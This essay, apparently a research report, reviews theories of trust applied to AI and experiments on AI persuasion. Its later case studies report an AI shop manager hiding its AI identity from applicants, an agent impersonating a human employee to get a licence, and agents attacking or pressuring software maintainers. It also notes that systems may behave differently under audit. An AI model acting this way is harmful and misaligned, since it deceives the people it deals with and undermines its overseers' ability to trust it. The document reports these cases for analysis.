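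A company could use this method for its AI by spending money it can recover only through years of honest business. Przepiorka and Diekmann mention advertising as an ordinary example, because a maker of poor goods gains little from attracting customers who won't buy twice.

In their experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, however, letting people send costly signals did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions reduced it. The researchers think this happened because many of the people with no long-term interest behaved honourably anyway. If a group is already fairly trustworthy, expecting a gift may only make people who don't give one look suspicious.

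### Hostages and pledges

Another way to be believed is to put something at risk. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. He can then truthfully tell the seller that a higher price is not worth paying. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the pledge holds only if the third party refuses.

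Schelling's buyer used his pledge to get a better price, but a pledge can also help two people cooperate. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, uses "hostage" for anything valuable that a person will lose if he abuses someone's trust. If the hostage is worth more than he would gain by abusing that trust, it gives him a sufficient reason not to. In the trading game, cheating brings 5 instead of 3, so a hostage worth more than 2 is enough.

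Raub takes an extreme example from Schelling's later work. A kidnapper wants to release her prisoner but fears that he will go to the police. The prisoner can reassure her by confessing something that would expose him to blackmail, or by committing such an act in front of her. In a more ordinary case, an employee buys a house near a new job, which makes it expensive for him to leave once his employer has trained him. Raub notes that a hostage of this kind, besides binding the person who gives it, compensates the victim if she receives it. It may also be a signal, since someone who planned to leave would probably not have bought the house. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, adds that such commitments appear mainly where people have made specialised investments that they can't undo.

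A hostage, meaning something a party forfeits if it breaks a promise, binds only a party that values it. This is a difficulty for an AI, which has no property such as a house to give up. It could pledge its reputation, but Schelling observed that such a pledge requires publicity, and an AI that can drop its persona loses little by breaking the pledge.

### Feelings that are hard to fake

Some people behave well even when nobody could catch them. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argued that emotions can serve as a kind of hostage, because a man who would feel guilty about cheating a friend has something to lose even if the friend never finds out. Others can benefit from his guilt only if they can recognise people who feel it, and Frank pointed to blushes, tones of voice and facial expressions that are hard to control as signs. The finding that players who had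 talked to each other could judge who was likely to cooperate gives this some support.

Software can make a synthetic face blush just as easily whether or not the system intends to cheat. So even if an AI had something like guilt, its face and voice would be poor evidence of it. Its words would be little better, because language models learn to describe feelings from the writing of people who had them.

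The psychologist Anat Perry makes a similar argument about empathy in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). She holds that people value empathy partly because it takes effort and nobody can give it to everyone. An AI can give someone attention without effort and without taking time away from anyone else.

This would explain why people felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied, but not why most of Shi and colleagues' participants chose to confide in one. An AI may be easier to talk to because it has nothing to lose. That may help it comfort people, but it doesn't give them a reason to lend it money.

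### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires goodwill. Annette Baier said that it does, and Karen Jones added that we expect the person we trust to be moved by the thought that we are counting on her. Russell Hardin held instead that I trust you because I think it is in your interest to look after mine, usually because you want our relationship to continue. An AI would need feelings to qualify under the first two accounts, but only a stake in the future under Hardin's.

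*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. Ryan accepts that we can have confidence in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. But he says it cannot betray us, because it feels nothing about our dependence on it and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. He thinks theories such as Hardin's, which base trust only on what someone is likely to do, describe reliance rather than trust.

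Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him, but they don't trust him, and if he lapsed they would be disappointed without feeling betrayed. Ryan also worries that if people call an AI trustworthy, its makers may find it easier to blame the machine for harm that they should answer for.

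If Ryan is right about the employer, then no fine, bond or threat of loss could make an AI trustworthy, because these all work through fear. But the same reasoning would rule out much of what people ordinarily call trust, including trust among the New York diamond merchants, who would have lost their families and neighbours by cheating. Those merchants may also have cared about each other, and an outsider would find it hard to separate the two motives.

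The distinction still has practical consequences, because goodwill may keep someone honest when nobody is watching and fear will not.

Several replies try to make room for trust in machines:

- Mark Coeckelbergh says that machines can appear to us as something like other people, and that this is enough for a kind of "quasi-trust". Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced.
- Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani say that we already trust mixed networks of people and software, such as an auction on eBay. Ryan answers that eBay's users rely on the website and trust the company.
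- *(E)-Trust and Its Function* lists further arguments, which it sets out to refute. Some people do experience trust in AI, we trust animals and institutions, and relations between humans and AI may need a standard of their own.
- Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a middle position in which a human and an AI application together form one agent and the human takes responsibility.

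*Keep Trusting* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, as calling the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

The appeal to animals is the hardest to dismiss, since many people would say they trust a dog with their children. Ryan thinks we can only be disappointed in a dog, and he may be right, but a dog does seem to care about its family. His argument also concerns narrow systems built for one task, which he describes as following criteria set by their designers. Newer systems pick up much of their behaviour in training without anyone specifying it, so his description fits them less well, although this is no evidence that they feel anything.

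The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, people who wrongly believe that a machine chooses to be kind can still trust it. Ryan claims that their trust is a mistake. Both can be right, and an AI could gain a great deal of influence from people who make that mistake.

### What could replace a personal stake?

If an AI has nothing to lose, someone else can put something at risk on its behalf or check its conduct. In most of these arrangements, the user ends up trusting a human or an institution.

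| Arrangement | Who loses if the AI cheats | Whom the user ends up trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's liability | The owner | The owner, and the courts that can make it pay |
| Money held as a bond | Whoever put up the money | Whoever holds the money and judges complaints |
| Outside audit | The auditor, if it missed something it should have caught | The auditor |
| Inspection of the system's workings | Nobody directly | The researchers who interpret the results |
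| Property that the AI owns | The AI | The AI, and the courts that can seize the property |

**Liability.** Ryan wants companies to be liable for harm their systems cause, and notes that makers of self-driving vehicles have begun to accept this. Liability gives the owner a reason to build a careful system and supervise it, but has less effect on an owner who has few assets or can't be traced. It also affects the AI only through the owner. A dishonest employee may fear dismissal and his employer's anger, but an AI pursuing its own aims might not care that its owner had to pay.

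Suppose an operator posts a $1,000 bond, which it forfeits if someone catches its AI cheating. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, cheating costs the operator 0.5 × 1,000 = $500 on average, so the bond deters cheating that would gain less than $500. If the chance is 10 per cent, the same bond deters only cheating that would gain up to $100, and deterring a gain of $500 would take a $5,000 bond.

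A bond also signals honesty, because it costs an honest operator less than it costs a cheat. With a $1,000 deposit, an honest operator gets the money back and loses only the interest, about $50 a year at 5 per cent, while a cheat expects to lose $500.

This is harder with many users. If one bond of $1,000 covers 10,000 users and the AI cheats them all at once, the expected loss is still $500, or 5 cents a user. Even certain detection would raise it only to 10 cents. A separate bond for each user would tie up $10 million and cost $500,000 a year in interest. That is about a third of the $1.5 million a year that the conversations would cost at the prices used earlier. A serious company could afford the bonds, although they would remove some of the advantage of being cheap.

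The operator must not be able to buy off whoever holds the bond, the way Schelling's seller bought off the third party. Bonds may also make it harder for goodwill to develop. Kuwabara explains that when contracts or monetary penalties enforce good behaviour, people may attribute the behaviour to the enforcement. If the enforcement then ends, they can be less trusting than people who never had it. People might therefore rely on a bonded AI for years without developing much affective trust in it.

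**Audits.** Schelling noted that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, because an honest person can show evidence such as accounts checked by a respected firm. An auditor has a reputation to protect, as did the Florentines who guaranteed an exile's conduct, and can lend an unknown system some credibility. But companies often choose and pay their auditors. An audit also covers only one version of a system at one time, and a system that can tell when it is being examined may behave differently afterwards.

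Researchers can examine an AI's parameters and internal activity to check its motives, as nobody can with a friend. Kirk and colleagues found the activity in a model that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, and turned it up and down. An opinion article in Scientific American is therefore too pessimistic in calling inspection hopeless because nobody can look through trillions of parameters to explain a particular decision. Still, adjusting one trait does not come close to certifying that a system has honest intentions.

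Researchers can also test a machine far more often than a person would tolerate. Yan and colleagues asked 20 language models to predict what share of the money a receiver in a trust game would return, after showing them five earlier results. They used each answer to generate the next five results until the answers settled, which should reveal what the model predicts when evidence no longer influences it. This took about 8,100 questions per model. GPT-4.1's settled predictions came closest to the human average, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were lower.

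These expectations also helped to predict how much GPT-4.1 returned when it played the receiver itself, with a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual returns. But a version of the prediction that assumed nothing about the model's expectations reached 0.79, so the long procedure added little. The money was also imaginary, and a user has to trust someone's claim that the model she talks to is the one the researchers tested.

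In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AI systems with different goals each have reason to attack before the other does. If the two sides could make binding contracts, they could trade, and the prospect of further trade would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace.

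This is the only arrangement discussed here in which the AI itself would lose by cheating, so only this one could justify trusting the AI in Hardin's sense. Ryan would presumably still call it reliance. It would work only if the AI wanted things that money can buy and expected to be around to use them, and the law would have to settle which of its many copies owned the account. The limits on a bond also apply. An AI that owned $1,000 and had an even chance of being caught would lose an average of $500 of its own money by stealing $600, so it would still gain from the theft.

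Property also has a drawback that the other arrangements don't, because an AI with money can gain influence without trust by paying people to do things. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with preventing conflict, and their proposal would do less to reassure someone who wonders whether her AI companion cares about her.

### Experiments on an AI's stakes

There seems to be no published experiment that gives an AI something to lose and measures whether people then trust it more. The closest experiment, by Godazgar and colleagues, found a negligible difference between AI players acting for a human and AI players acting independently. But it varied who would benefit from the AI's bargaining, and nobody was led to think that the AI would suffer for behaving badly.

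In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Margaret Traeger and colleagues, 2020), groups of three people played a cooperative game with a robot. In some groups the robot made vulnerable remarks at the end of each round, such as admitting a mistake. In others it made neutral remarks or said nothing. People who heard the vulnerable remarks talked more with one another and thought better of their group. But the main results concerned how the people treated one another. The robot also risked nothing by admitting its mistakes, so a dishonest robot could have made the same remarks just as easily.

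## Does trust in an AI give it influence over what people do?

Trust in an AI could help it change someone's opinion, get a single request granted, or hold a lasting claim on that person's help. Only the last of these is relationship capital, which lets its holder ask for a favour or an introduction months later and expect some loyalty even when a rival makes a better offer. In large experiments, AI systems have changed opinions and had small requests granted in a single conversation with people who had no particular reason to trust the AI. The evidence on lasting claims comes from a handful of unusual cases in which human operators did much of the work.

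### Against champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

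The human persuaders were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, and a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

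| Who argued | Number of persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a four-round tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | – | About 13 points |

The coaching gave the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.20). None of the 318 estimates for individual humans was above the AI's average.

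The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. The claims did not have to be true, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

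The AI therefore seems to have won more by supplying facts than by building rapport. People who accept a stranger's facts without checking them do trust the stranger a little, but in the way they trust a reference book.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, or ask them to guess. Many may have guessed anyway, since a human can't write 300 words in a second. Participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like than the full-speed one.

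### A pound for charity

The fourth experiment measured how much people donated after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The eighteen canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

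Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap is much better established, and it came more from larger gifts than from extra donors.

The canvassers were not used to working by typing, which took away any advantage they usually get from meeting people in person. They also couldn't paste in prepared answers. The stakes were tiny, and the money went to a well-known charity. People who are less generous towards machines might have given less if the AI had asked for money for itself. Still, the result agrees with the week-long chat study, in which more people installed an app when the AI asked than when the human did.

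In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Opinions were a median of ten months old by then.

| Measure | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Shift in opinion 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Effect on a new donation about 4.5 months later | None detected | None detected |

The AI kept a 1.5-point lead on opinions, but nearly all of its effect had disappeared. In the donation follow-up, participants received another £1 and decided what to do with it without a new conversation, so this measured whether the first appeal was still working. To find out whether people had become more willing to do what the AI asked, the researchers would have had to send the same AI back to ask again and compare its success with that of an AI the participants had never met.

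### Telling people about the machine, or about its aim

An AI label makes people send less money in trust games, but it seems to affect persuasion much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about its author.

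The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). It was almost the same with the AI label as with no label. Among participants who believed the label, the gap between the AI and human labels was 1.82 points and close to significant (p = 0.063). Older people reacted worse to the AI label, by about 3 points. The label also presented the AI favorably, as an expert, and Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views. For messages of this kind, an AI label may reduce persuasion slightly but is unlikely to reduce it much.

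In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. They instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, and only the information participants saw on the screen varied.

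| What participants saw | Shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade and to hide its goal | 6.3 points |

The plain label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. The experiment is good evidence that a disclosed AI can persuade people, but weak evidence of how people respond when they learn that what they took for a human is an AI.

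Showing people the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its effect. They rated the conversation as more manipulative, argued back more, and felt less warmly towards the chatbot. They also thought the campaign used less acceptable methods and deserved stronger penalties. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell how much of this came from the intention to persuade and how much from the instruction to conceal it, because participants saw both at once.

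Trust games and persuasion experiments probably differ because a sender in a trust game has to judge the other player, while someone who reads an argument can judge the argument itself and may not much care who made it. The speaker's integrity comes into question again when a chatbot is told to conceal its goal. Even with that instruction, the chatbot moved people by 6.3 points, about as far as the professional canvassers had. A speaker can evidently influence people who have good reason to doubt its motives.

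### A partner's advice about money

Trust matters more when people must choose whose advice to follow. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky. In the first, people in relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a riskier and a safer investment fund. Either their romantic partner or an automated adviser then recommended switching to the other fund.

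Participants were more willing to switch when the recommendation came from their partner. Both advisers gave the same recommendation, so the difference came from whom people imagined giving it. Cognitive and affective trust both helped explain the choice, but affective trust explained more.

In a second experiment, with 298 people, some received the advice from an automated adviser called Alex. They were as willing to follow it as people who received it from their own partner. It would be surprising if a first name gave an adviser as much influence as years together. Each of the three groups had about 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between Alex and the partner. The inheritance was also imaginary, and Dolan gives no effect sizes. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' larger study, a name and a friendlier manner did not make people send a chatbot more money.

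Two more experiments included a partner who had used AI to prepare the advice. Participants followed this partner as readily as one who had worked alone, and preferred both to the AI by itself. The last experiment used real funds instead of invented ones and had the same result.

These findings fit the persuasion experiments better than they first appear to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with strangers, and acknowledge that its lead may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust. Hermann and Alberhasky compared an AI with the person each participant was closest to, and the AI lost unless it had a name.

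### Gifts to Truth Terminal

Evidence on lasting claims has to come from AI systems that dealt with people over months under their own names. Truth Terminal was one of the first to attract money. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on an open Llama model, trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, and gave it limited freedom to post on X, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

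On 9 July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal about $50,000 in bitcoin. IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* reported that he had found Truth Terminal's proposed terms "acceptable" and looked forward to updates. That October someone created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT in response to Truth Terminal's posts. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, and the price soared. By then Truth Terminal's wallet held nearly half a million dollars, which The Daily Dot attributed to donations from traders in such tokens.

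Ayrey had a large part in this, though some admirers described it as an AI making its own fortune. IBTimes reported that he filtered the AI's replies before they appeared, though he called the posts its own. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that he admitted the system was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. The AI also did not create the token.

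People gave money to something they knew was an AI, and gave far more than participants in any laboratory game, but they may not have trusted it. Andreessen could easily afford the gift and seems to have enjoyed the joke. The traders had a financial interest in keeping attention on a token they owned. Neither motive would necessarily lead anyone to help Truth Terminal again once the novelty wore off.

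### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, uses an AI agent called Luna to manage Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an order to run a profitable shop. Luna found contractors on Yelp, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It also chose the stock and set the prices.

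The shop's contractors, applicants and staff were dealing with a funded company that had an AI as its manager. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. By Luna's estimate, the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000, so it could not have paid them out of its own earnings.

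Luna also did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". One worker it hired asked whether he would speak to a human at any point in the process. Luna said no, and he still took the job.

The closest an employee came to doing Luna a favour was on the opening weekend. Luna had forgotten to schedule anyone, so it contacted its new employees, and one agreed to come in at the last minute. Someone in a new job has ordinary reasons to agree to that, whoever the manager is.

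The company reported Luna's first dismissal in August 2026. A worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna had responded with warnings and extra training. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

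A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, concedes that the shop's staff create a warmth that Luna can't provide through a screen, and that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI. That curiosity does not seem to have lasted. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that there were no customers when a reporter visited in September.

Andon Labs' other projects have had similar problems:

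- At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made the job offers itself, Fortune (2026) reported. When it applied for an alcohol licence, however, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give a human priority.
- An earlier agent, which ran a vending machine at Anthropic's offices, let staff talk it into steep discounts. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal manipulated another AI vending machine into giving away its whole stock.

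A generous human shopkeeper can expect some goodwill in return. There is no sign that people who got free goods from a vending machine felt they owed it anything, but nobody seems to have investigated this.

The users who campaigned to save GPT-4o came closer to loyalty than anyone else in these cases, although they were also defending a product they wanted to keep using.

An AI that can't win someone's cooperation may try pressure. WTOP reported that an AI agent published a thousand-word attack on the character of Scott Shambaugh, a Denver software engineer, after he rejected its code. The agent's owner later said he had trained it to be assertive, according to WTOP. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on agents that used false identities to pressure a software maintainer.

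### Does persuasion make relationships less necessary?

An AI can probably influence people without a lasting relationship when it needs many of them each to do something small, such as give a pound or change a vote. It can approach strangers, and none of them has to remember it. The main difficulty is that the effect fades. If the shift in opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shrank at a steady rate, it would have halved about every three and a half months. An AI would therefore have to reach people shortly before they decide or contact them repeatedly, and strangers have no reason to let it come back.

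Relationships also get people to listen in the first place. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and they point out that their long conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Suppose that 1 in 100 strangers would give an AI 14 minutes, and that 60 in 100 of a woman's friends and colleagues would give her the same. If the AI shifts a listener's opinion by 13 points and she shifts it by 5, the AI moves the people it approaches by 0.13 points on average, and she moves hers by 3. The AI would have to approach about 23 strangers to have the same total effect as she has by approaching one friend or colleague.

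Software can do that cheaply, so the AI still has the advantage where every person counts the same. It loses that advantage when one senator or one bank manager makes the decision. Persuasion is also a poor substitute for trust when the other party has to risk something of their own. A good argument may convince an investor that a founder is worth meeting, but she will hesitate to introduce him to her friends until she knows how he behaves, because her own reputation suffers if he lets them down.

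Widespread persuasive AI could even make relationships more valuable. If both sides of a dispute can produce 37 plausible claims in a few minutes and listeners can't tell which are false, they have to decide whom to believe in some other way, such as by asking someone they have known for years. Something similar happened on a small scale when language models made good job proposals easy to write and employers stopped giving the proposals much weight. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens with persuasion, since participants in these experiments heard only one side.

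An AI might also gain influence through people's relationships with each other. Hermann and Alberhasky's participants accepted advice from a partner who had consulted an AI as readily as they accepted the partner's own advice. A system that advises millions of spouses, doctors and managers could affect many decisions this way, even if the people making those decisions had no opinion of the system. The relationships would still belong to the advisers, who could stop consulting the system, but they would first have to notice a reason to.
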